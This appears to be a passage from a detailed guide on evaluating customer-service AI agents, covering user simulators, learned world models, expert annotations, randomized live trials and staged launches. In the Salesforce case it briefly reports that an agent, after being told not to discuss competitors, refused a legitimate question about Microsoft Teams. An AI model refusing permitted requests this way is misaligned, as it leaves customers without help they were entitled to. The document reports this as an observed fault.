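The customer-service benchmark tau-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer receives a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent must handle the request within company policy. A program then checks the final state of the database. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators in place of the people.

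The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most general-purpose simulators, its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%. A shop relying on the simulator with the highest rate would have missed about two in five of the failures.

The simulators were more cooperative than people and wrote differently. These are the shares of customer messages with each feature when GPT-4o played the customer:

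| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to volunteer information. In the air purifier task, one participant answered in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. An agent tested only with customers like the GPT-4o one never has to interpret vague messages.

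Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave success rates below the human figure, but this doesn't mean they were more realistic. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates to the models' trouble following complex instructions, and one of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. With GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A shop comparing two agents could easily mistake a gap that size for an improvement in the agent.

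They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were defined by how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth level | 60% | 39.0% |
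| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The two averages differed by only about five points, but the typical gap at a single level was 15.1 points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled in the averages, as they did with replayed conversations.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to luck, because the same five runs defined the difficulty levels and supplied the simulated scores. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. Luck is a less likely explanation for the overestimate at the fourth level. The agent completed about 68% of all the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so on a second try its score on the fourth-level tasks would more likely have risen from 60% than fallen to 39%.

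The simulation also represented some groups less accurately than others. For US speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time and the typical gap was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time and the gap was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for Indians and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. A shop that tested only in simulation could therefore fail to notice which customers its agent serves worst.

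Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. Most failures with people came from the customer's side, through misunderstandings or half-followed instructions. A shop working from the simulated failures would focus on correcting the agent's actions, when it might gain more by making the agent better at handling confused customers.

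Better instructions may not fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its messages became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty more than twice as often as people did. The typical gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues used a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the gap for some of the worst-represented groups.

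### Success according to whom

A simulation also needs a rule for deciding whether the case ended well. When tau-bench's database check marked a conversation with a participant as a failure, the participant judged it a success 70.6% of the time. When the check marked a success, 33% of participants judged the result a failure or only partly successful. Participants may have missed errors in the database, so their verdicts may also be wrong. But a shop that cares whether customers come back can't rely on a database check alone, even if the simulated conversation is realistic.

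### Customers with their own money at stake

The people in both studies were playing roles too. None of them was waiting for a real order or stood to lose money if the agent failed. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations in which a language model rated the participant as having played the part properly, which may have removed some of the confusion that real customers bring. So although their 63.6% is a better standard than a simulator's score, it does not measure how the agent performs with real customers.

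*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these parents, 793 paid. In a sample of 374 conversations, Chen gave a simulator the real history up to some point and asked it for the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

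Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of real messages showed someone considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated one asked about the price. The difference was especially large after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the offer. A company that used simulation to choose its sales tactics would probably pick ones that were too pushy.

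Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. On a five-stage scale from resisting to deciding, the average error fell from +0.24 to −0.04. But the simulator still made non-buyers slightly too keen, and it now made buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose half of the kettle shop's customers will leave when the agent asks for a photo, and the conversation so far doesn't show which half. A perfect simulator would make half of its customers leave, but not reliably the same half. Its customers would therefore seem too willing to continue when compared with the real customers who left, and too reluctant when compared with those who stayed, which is the pattern Chen found. A shop that wants an average over thousands of cases needs the right share of customers to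 leave, so the instruction may have helped more than Chen allows. But the test covered only single messages, and small errors could still add up over a whole conversation.

### A simulator trained on the company's records

A company can also train a *world model*, a program that learns from records what usually happens next. One example is the learned simulator that had a mean rank correlation of +0.82 in the earlier comparison of estimators for language-model agents. Liu and colleagues call it ADWM, short for Autoregressive Diffusion World Model.

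ADWM does not write out the next web page or message. It generates 64 numbers that summarise it:

1. An encoder turns the current observation into 64 numbers, and an adapter converts these into a form that the agent's language model can take as input.
2. The agent chooses an action.
3. ADWM starts with 64 random numbers and adjusts them in 50 steps until they resemble a plausible next observation, given the history and the action. This technique, called diffusion, is also common in image generators.
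4. Further small networks predict the reward and whether the task has ended. If it hasn't, the cycle starts again.

If h is the history, a the action and o′ a possible next observation, ADWM aims to generate o′ with a probability proportional to

P(o′ | h) × P(a | o′, h) × C(o′)

The first factor is larger for observations that often followed such a history in the records, and the second is larger for those that fit the action just taken. By Bayes' rule, the two together describe what usually follows that action. C(o′) is the chance that the recorded policy and the agent would choose the same actions after o′.

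This last factor can distort the result, because a customer's reply doesn't depend on whether the agent and the workers would agree about what to do next. Suppose 70% of customers who are asked for a photo send a clear one and 30% send a blurred one. Workers then do what the agent would do in half of the cases with a clear photo, but in only a tenth of those with a blurred one. The factor changes the odds of a clear photo from 70:30 to 35:3, so 92% of the simulated photos would be clear.

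Liu and colleagues state that, with a perfect model of the records, the method would reproduce the agent's true trajectories, but their proof drops the recorded policy's action probabilities, which do not cancel. In practice, they weaken C and look only five steps ahead. Removing C made rankings on the shopping benchmark much worse, so C may help rank agents even while it distorts their predicted results.

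The validation tested only rankings, and the estimates were far from the true success rates. On household tasks described in text, one agent succeeded 15.3% of the time and scored 0.554, while a version that acted entirely at random never succeeded but scored 0.541. The algorithm in the appendix seems to score a simulated run by its resemblance to recorded successes instead of by predicted rewards, which might explain why the scores don't behave like success rates. The ranking was also unstable. Five runs with different random numbers gave rank correlations between −0.10 and +0.82 for that agent, and averaging the scores before computing the correlation gave +0.67.

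A world model is least reliable where it has few records of what followed the agent's action. If no worker ever asked for a photo, ADWM would have to construct the customer's reply from what customers wrote after other messages, such as thanks for a replacement. The household agent's simulator learned from only 256 records, about nine of them successes, and had the lowest rank correlation of the six. The shortage of data may explain this, but Liu and colleagues did not vary the amount of data to find out. They also did not test an agent whose actions were entirely missing from the records. Accurate predictions on held-out records are little evidence that ADWM will estimate an agent's results well, because the size of its prediction errors had no consistent relation to the accuracy of its estimates.

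### Asking experts what would have happened

Experienced workers could estimate some of the missing outcomes. Tang and Wiens (2023) call these estimates counterfactual annotations in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*. For an action that nobody took, the worker estimates what the total result would have been if the agent had taken it and then handled the rest of the case.

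Adding these answers to the data as extra cases gives biased results even if every answer is correct. Suppose half of all cases are easy and succeed whatever anyone does, and the other half always fail, so any policy succeeds 50% of the time. The shop has one record of each kind, and an expert comments only on the easy one, correctly saying that a photo request would also have worked. Adding that answer as a third record makes two of the three cases easy, which raises the estimated success rate from one half to two thirds.

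Tang and Wiens keep the mix fixed by splitting each case's weight between what happened and what the expert estimates, so that every case still counts once. When experts have annotated every alternative action and all actions get equal weight, the value of a case from a given step onwards is

π(worker's action) × (recorded result of this step + value from the next step) + sum over other actions of π(action) × expert's estimate

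where π is the agent's probability of choosing the action. If the agent always makes the same choice in the same state, this becomes very simple. The shop follows the record for as long as the agent agrees with the worker. At the first disagreement, it discards the rest of the record and uses the expert's estimate instead. A shadow log shows where that point is, so the expert has to answer at most one question per case.

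In the earlier example of 1,000 one-decision cases, the worker took the agent's action in 740, and 694 of those ended well. The other 260 were 80 easy cases and 180 hard ones. If experts correctly estimate that the agent's action would succeed in 95% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, they add 166 successes. The total is then 860, which gives the correct success rate of 86%. If their estimates are too high by an average of ten percentage points across the 260 cases, the result rises to 88.6%.

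Longer cases rely much more on opinion. With 90% agreement at each of 20 steps, 88% of cases contain a disagreement, so the result would depend mostly on the experts' answers. Random errors in those answers would tend to average out, but an error the experts all share would not, and workers who have never seen customers deal with the agent may well share one.

Tang and Wiens tested the method on a simulator of sepsis patients, with possible results between −1 and 1.

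| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling without annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Correct annotations added as extra cases | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Correct annotations, reweighted | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Annotations that assume the old policy continues, reweighted | 0.070 | 0.96 |

The last row may be the most relevant to the shop. A worker who is asked what would have followed a photo request will probably imagine handling the rest of the case personally instead of leaving it to the agent. Tang and Wiens partly corrected this error with a model fitted to the records, reducing it to 0.028. However, they calculated the annotations from the simulator and involved no clinicians, so the study shows how much good answers would help but doesn't test whether experts can give them.

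### Checking forecasts against live results

To validate a simulator, the shop could write down the simulator's forecasts before launch, decide how large an error is acceptable, and then compare the forecasts with what happens. The forecasts might include the share of customers who send a clear photo, the share of cases the agent resolves and the average cost. A team that already knows the live results can keep adjusting the simulator until it matches them, but that match is weak evidence that the next forecast will be accurate.

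The shop could partly check the simulator before launch. In cases where workers asked for a photo, it could hide the customers' replies, have the simulator write its own, and compare the two sets. This would test how well the simulator imitates customers talking to a person, but not how customers would respond to the agent.

Few companies seem to have published such comparisons. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer service agents already in use, acknowledges that its simulator has not yet been compared with live service on customer behaviour, conversation length, tool use or types of failure.

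*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated conversations for four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. The simulator, Snowglobe, is made by Guardrails AI, which employs two of the paper's authors. A language model checked each conversation for five kinds of failure. Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. When a language model with a plain prompt played the customer instead, the best version ranked last.

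The correlation between simulated and live failure scores was 0.74. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four versions. A correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers were also far wordier than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones.

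Nubank then used simulation to choose which changes to try on customers, with a pass mark fixed in advance. In a live test, a new agent for managing cards raised the share of cases completed without human help by 4.9 percentage points. But Nubank had used the simulation to compare versions of the new agent with each other, while the live test compared it with the older delivery agent, so the gain doesn't show that the simulated difference was accurate. A later change of language model raised the share by another 8.8 points. Alcobaça and colleagues published no numerical forecast for either gain. They also don't report live results for versions that failed the simulation, so readers can't tell whether it rejects good ones. The simulation used invented results in place of any tool that could change a record, so it could not reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

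*UserArena* (2026) compares the size of a simulated effect with a live one. A shopping platform had tested two policies on real users and measured how the click rate changed. In a simulation with 10,000 users, GPT-6-Sol overestimated the change by a factor of about 1.6 and GPT-6-Luna by a factor of about 2.2. The most accurate simulator underestimated it by 28.7%. All the simulators got the direction right, but a shop deciding whether an agent is worth its cost would also need to know the size. The comparison covers only one experiment, and its results were already on record.

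A company with many past experiments could test its simulator on all of them. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) did this with 55 live tests on a food recommendation platform, giving the simulated users only information from before each test. As a similar precaution, Siddiqui and Perera set the criteria before each comparison of their simulated contact centres with old call records.

A simulator's past accuracy may not carry over to a new agent. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that the model and the user shape the conversation together, so simulated users may send the model different messages than real users would. A simulator that correctly predicts how customers answer a friendly request for a photo could still be wrong about how they respond when a new version of the agent demands one.

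## How much live exposure is needed to see what a shadow run misses?

Simulated customers can differ from real ones in ways that only appear in live use, so the shop eventually has to let the agent act on real cases. A few thousand randomly chosen cases are enough to measure a moderate change in the share the agent resolves, but too few to rule out rare serious harm. A trial of that size can also miss almost all of the agent's effects on queues and staff.

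### Four ways to let the agent act

| Form of live use | What the shop can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A worker approves each action before it takes effect | What follows the actions that workers approve | What would have followed the rejected ones |
| The agent handles a random share of cases | Replies, later steps and outcomes under the agent's whole policy | Effects that appear only at scale |
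| Chance decides between the agent and a worker at chosen steps | The effect of the agent's choice at those steps | The result of the agent handling the whole case |
| The agent handles everything in one region or time block | Effects on queues, stock and staff | Whether something else changed at the same time, unless the shop uses many regions or blocks |

When workers approve an agent's proposals before they take effect, the agent gets real replies to its own messages, which never happens in a shadow run. But if workers approve 90% of proposals at each of 20 steps, only 12% of cases run entirely on the agent's choices. Those cases are probably easier than the rest, because workers found nothing to correct in them. GitHub's rollout guide has no approval stage and goes straight from a stand-in target to live changes.

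*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes a hiring experiment that is a recent model for running an agent live on a random share of cases. The experiment randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer.

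The method of randomising single steps comes from research on health apps. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Murphy, 2015) proposes randomising each moment at which an app might prompt someone to exercise, which can mean hundreds or thousands of random choices per person. Each time a customer reports damage, the shop could toss a coin to decide whether to use the agent's photo request or the worker's own choice. It would then know the probability of each action, which off-policy evaluation needs and workers' ordinary records lack. But if the shop tossed a coin at all 20 steps, the agent would control every step in only about one case in a million.

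### Why the agent's cases should be a random sample

Suppose the agent is slightly worse than the workers at everything.

| | Share of cases | Workers resolve | Agent resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 75% | 80% | 77% |
| Hard cases | 25% | 40% | 37% |
| All cases | 100% | 70% | 67% |

If the shop gives the agent the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to workers, the agent resolves 77% and the workers 40%. The agent looks 37 points better, though it is 3 points worse on the same mix of cases. If the shop assigns cases at random, both groups get about three easy cases for every hard one, and the agent resolves roughly 67% and the workers roughly 70%. Random assignment also balances things nobody recorded, such as customers' patience.

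Collecting more sessions doesn't remove bias in how they were selected. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) compares a customer service agent with an older system that only looked up documents. Reviewers judged 1,508 sessions from each system and rated 89.52% of the agent's accurate, against 79.00% of the older system's. The sampling error on that gap is less than 3 points either way. But customers reached the two systems by different routes, so the paper rightly calls the comparison descriptive.

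Sometimes a company's own rule makes it possible to avoid the problem. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that used AI callers with fairly fixed scripts to chase late payments. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days. Small and large debts differ too much to compare directly, so they compared debts just below the limit with debts just above it. After about a month, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount, and after a year about 5 points less. This method works only near the limit, so it can't show how the AI would do with much larger debts.

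Even after random assignment, the shop can bring the bias back by scoring only the cases the agent finishes. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that an agent's satisfaction scores usually rise if it passes hard cases and frustrated customers to people. The shop should count every case under whoever received it first, including cases later handed to someone else.

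At the Chinese lender, an upgraded AI caller collected 3 percentage points more by the fifth day. When people took over on day six, they collected 3 points less than before the upgrade, because the better AI had left them the more difficult borrowers. The lender collected about the same amount overall.

### How many cases a trial needs

If the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of cases it needs in each group is

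n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. For a fall from 70% to 67%, n is about 3,750. For a fall from 70% to 69%, it is about 33,000, because the squared difference is in the denominator.

The groups don't have to be equal. Giving the agent a smaller share of the cases exposes fewer customers but makes the trial longer, as these figures show for a shop with 10,000 cases a week.

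| Agent's share | Cases the agent handles | Cases in total | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,750 | 7,500 | Less than 1 |
| 5% | 2,020 | 40,400 | 4 |
| 1% | 1,940 | 194,000 | 19 |

Running the trial at 1% instead of 5% exposes only about 80 fewer customers to the agent and takes 15 more weeks. A 1% trial therefore suits a company with a very large number of cases, or a brief first check for obvious faults.

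Some outcomes are available for only a fraction of cases. When Nubank tested its card management agent, Alcobaça and colleagues measured completion without human help on a sample of about 27,800, but satisfaction on only about 2,000. They measured satisfaction as the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. In the later test of a new language model, this score changed by −1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to +1.6. They conclude that the new model matched the old one on satisfaction, but the interval also includes a fall of nearly 4 points.

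### Harm too rare to appear

Suppose the agent handles 3,000 independent cases without serious harm. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so at 95% confidence the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a company with 10,000 cases a week would average ten serious harms a week after a full launch.

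If n live cases all pass without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 harmless cases. A trial sized to detect a 3-point fall in resolved cases is therefore much too small to rule out the agent occasionally sending money to the wrong person.

The rule also assumes that the trial's cases resemble later ones. If the agent pays refunds twice whenever the payment system is slow, the shop learns almost nothing about that risk from 3,000 cases in a week when the system worked well. For harms like this, the shop would do better to deliberately slow down a copy of the payment system and see what the agent does.

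### Outcomes that take weeks

A trial has to last until its outcomes are known. If the shop counts a case as resolved only when the customer doesn't come back within 30 days, the four-week trial in the table takes more than eight weeks. Measuring repeat contacts can also require more cases. Detecting a rise in the repeat-contact rate from 10% to 11% takes about 14,700 cases in each group.

The Chinese lender's randomized experiment shows that stopping early can give the wrong answer in either direction. Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of the borrowers with larger debts who were late for the second time. The AI called half of them until the fifth day, after which people took over, while people called the other half throughout.

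| Days after the payment was due | Shortfall in the group that the AI called first |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 percentage points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |

A five-day test would have suggested a large permanent loss on that payment, but most of the loss later disappeared. The remaining 0.8 points barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments, which no 30-day test could have detected. The AI callers date from 2021 to 2023 and had obviously synthetic voices, so these effects may differ in size for current agents.

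The shop should randomly assign each customer once, to the agent or to a worker, and keep that assignment when the customer returns. If it randomizes each contact separately, a customer may get the agent on Monday and a worker on Wednesday, and Wednesday's result will partly reflect what happened on Monday. The shop also can't treat later contacts as new random comparisons, because the people who come back after talking to the agent may differ from those who come back after talking to a worker. Choi and colleagues restricted their main comparison to second late payments for this reason.

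### Effects that a small trial is too small to cause

Suppose a full launch would remove 10% of the staff's work. In the textbook queue model used earlier, that would cut the average wait from 9 call lengths to about 4. A trial on a tenth of the cases would remove only 1% of the work and cut the wait to about 8. Everyone who rings staff joins the same queue, so the wait would fall equally for people inside and outside the trial, and comparing the two groups would show no effect on waiting.

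When cases interfere like this, the shop can assign whole groups instead of single cases. Alibaba partly did this by assigning workers, which let it detect better ratings in chats the agent never handled. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes a way to check how much the choice matters. Researchers ran the same kind of pricing test in both arms of an experiment on the home-rental site Airbnb, assigning single listings in one arm and whole clusters in the other.

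A test on single listings can mislead because cheaper listings take bookings from their neighbours. If a price cut only moves ten bookings from unchanged listings to cheaper ones, the cheaper ones finish 20 bookings ahead, even though the site's total is unchanged. If neighbours share a cluster, most of this movement happens within the cluster and cancels out.

Grouping cases reduces precision because cases within a group resemble each other. Suppose each of the shop's service teams handles 500 cases during the trial, and 1% of the variation in results comes from differences between teams. The shop then needs six times as many cases as it would without grouping, or about 45 teams on each side, and few shops have that many.

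The alternative is a *switchback*, which turns the agent on and off for the whole shop in alternating blocks of time. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) recommends small switchbacks for internet services whose users share capacity. The drawback, as the paper explains, is that analysts typically treat each block as a single data point. A month of daily blocks gives about 30 data points, however many customers call.

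Effects also carry over from one block to the next. If workers leave a long queue at midnight, the agent starts the next day with it. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that ignoring carryover can make a better policy look much less beneficial than it is. In its model, the error of the standard analysis shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error can take a trial eight times as long, instead of the usual four times. Discarding the data just after each switch reduces the problem.

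Longer blocks reduce carryover but leave fewer blocks to compare. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong and Chin, 2024) used earlier data from a ride-sharing platform to choose the blocks, and the resulting design had a mean squared error 33% lower than the platform's existing one. If most of the error is random, that is like running the trial 50% longer. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) found that estimates built on a model of the queue can be considerably more accurate than the standard analysis. If the queue model is right, researchers can also randomly assign individual customers as usual and estimate how a small policy change would affect the whole queue.

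A switchback can't measure what customers learn over months, because they don't forget it when the shop turns the agent off. To measure that, the shop could release the agent in some regions and not others. Releasing it in only one region isn't enough, because a postal strike there could look like an effect of the agent. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends using several separate units where possible and combining their results, and the same reasoning applies to regions.

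### Targeted probes

A random share of cases spends much of the trial on situations the shop already understands. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding instead aim live trials, which they call probes, at the audit blind spots described earlier. Their measure of mismatch between the data and the agent is

Ψ = sum over states and actions of d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where d is how often the agent would be in state s and take action a, and q is how often that pair appears in the past cases and probes combined. The smallest possible value is 1, when the data match the agent's behaviour exactly. If the agent would often do something that the data never contain, Ψ is infinite. Under their conditions, the upper limit on the estimate's mean squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of cases.

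Suppose each case has one decision, whether to ask for a photo. The agent would ask half the time, and workers asked in 5% of 900 past cases. The shop can run 100 more cases.

| How the shop uses 100 more cases | Photo requests in the combined data | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Workers handle them as usual | 5% | 5.3 |
| The agent handles them | 9.5% | 2.9 |
| All of them get a photo request | 14.5% | 2.0 |

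In longer tasks, a probe can't start in the middle of a case. To learn what the agent does with a blurred photo, somebody first has to ask for one. The algorithm therefore works in rounds:

1. It estimates from all the data so far how each action changes the state.
2. It uses this estimate to predict how often the agent would reach each state and take each action.
3. It finds the pattern of visits that would reduce the mismatch most, considering only patterns that a real sequence of actions could produce.
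4. It runs a batch of probes that follow this pattern and adds the results to the data.

After three rounds, it reweights all the cases with the marginal estimator described earlier. Li, Bi and Ding tested it on a small maze, a spacecraft-landing game, and a driving simulator that replays traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) of the estimated score.

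| Test | Past cases | Probes | Error with past cases only | Error when the agent itself runs the probes | Error with targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (true score 3.0) | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Landing (true score about 14) | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

Targeting helped most when probes were scarce. With 200 probes in the maze, running the agent without targeting was nearly as accurate as targeting. In the last row, running the agent without targeting did slightly better, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The landing estimate was still off by more than a third of the true score.

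The method assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, that the agent chooses from a limited set of actions with known probabilities, and that an action has the same effect in the probes as in the past cases. These assumptions are reasonable in a maze, but in customer service the log doesn't record the customer's patience, the actions are free text, and customers may answer a machine differently from a person.

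Even without the algorithm, the shop can use the shadow log to list situations where the agent often proposes something that workers almost never do, and assign more of its live cases to them. Workers could test some of these actions themselves by asking randomly chosen customers for a photo. That would show how customers respond to the request, though not to the agent's wording. However, the algorithm minimises error in the estimate, not harm to customers, and mistakes may do the most harm in the situations that workers avoid.

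### Two staged launches

Salesforce put an agent on its own help site in autumn 2024. Its *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* reports that in the first week it offered the agent to only 10% of logged-in users. This produced fewer than 150 conversations, which staff checked by hand. In a sample that small, a fault that affected 1 in 200 conversations had about an even chance of not appearing.

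The early conversations nevertheless revealed several problems. The agent mistook questions about the "live chat" product for requests to speak to a human. It also recommended a competitor's product, and after staff told it not to discuss competitors, it refused to answer a legitimate question about Microsoft Teams. A shadow run could have caught these errors because they are visible in the proposed reply, but it could not have shown that conversations would often run to eight or ten turns, which surprised the team.

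Ten months after the launch, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week, and Salesforce put its resolution rate at around 85%. Customers chose whether to use it, so this figure doesn't show how the agent compares with the support staff.

Nubank's launch of its card delivery agent provides better evidence, because it used live A/B tests. Gupta and colleagues describe ten successive variants, each starting with 1% of traffic and then receiving more. The baseline could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later variants could look up deliveries, detect frustration and eventually send a replacement card. The satisfaction score rose by 37 points. The share of customers who resolved their problem without a person also rose, by 29 percentage points, so the agent didn't improve its score simply by transferring more hard cases.

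The tests compared the agent with earlier automated versions, not with people. Gupta and colleagues also report that its satisfaction score came within 10 points of the human experts' score, but people received the cases the agent couldn't handle, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### Exposing customers to harm

The main objection to a live trial is that the agent's mistakes harm customers. Alcobaça and colleagues screen agents in simulation first because live experiments expose customers to failures that can erode trust. If the agent resolves 67% of cases instead of 70%, a trial that gives it 3,750 cases leaves about 110 more customers with unsolved problems. Launching without a trial would leave 300 more with unsolved problems every week, and the shop might not notice. This argument supports a trial only if the alternative is a launch. A shop with strong evidence that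 the agent is dangerous shouldn't try it on anyone.

The shop can also limit the damage. It can start the agent on actions that are easy to reverse, such as asking for a photo, and leave refunds to workers at first. It can cap spending, for example at £500 a day, which limits the agent's refunds to £14,000 over four weeks. Gupta and colleagues build their agents' tools so that repeating an instruction has no further effect, which prevents a second card or payment when the agent wrongly believes the first attempt failed. Their agents also make no irrevocable decisions about credit or debt, and they hand the conversation to a person when they lack data or confidence.

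Stopping rules work best if the shop sets them before the trial. A shop that stops at the first serious harm has a 92% chance of stopping within 500 cases if the true rate is 1 in 200. Smaller differences take longer to detect. If the shop checks the resolution rate every week for five weeks and stops whenever the difference passes a 5% significance test, it has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Using a 1% test at each check keeps that chance below 5%.

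Each protection also changes what the trial measures. With a £50 limit on refunds, the trial doesn't show how the agent handles larger ones, and with a supervisor ready to step in, it measures the agent and supervisor together. If the shop later raises the limit to £500 or removes the supervisor, it is launching a policy it hasn't tested.
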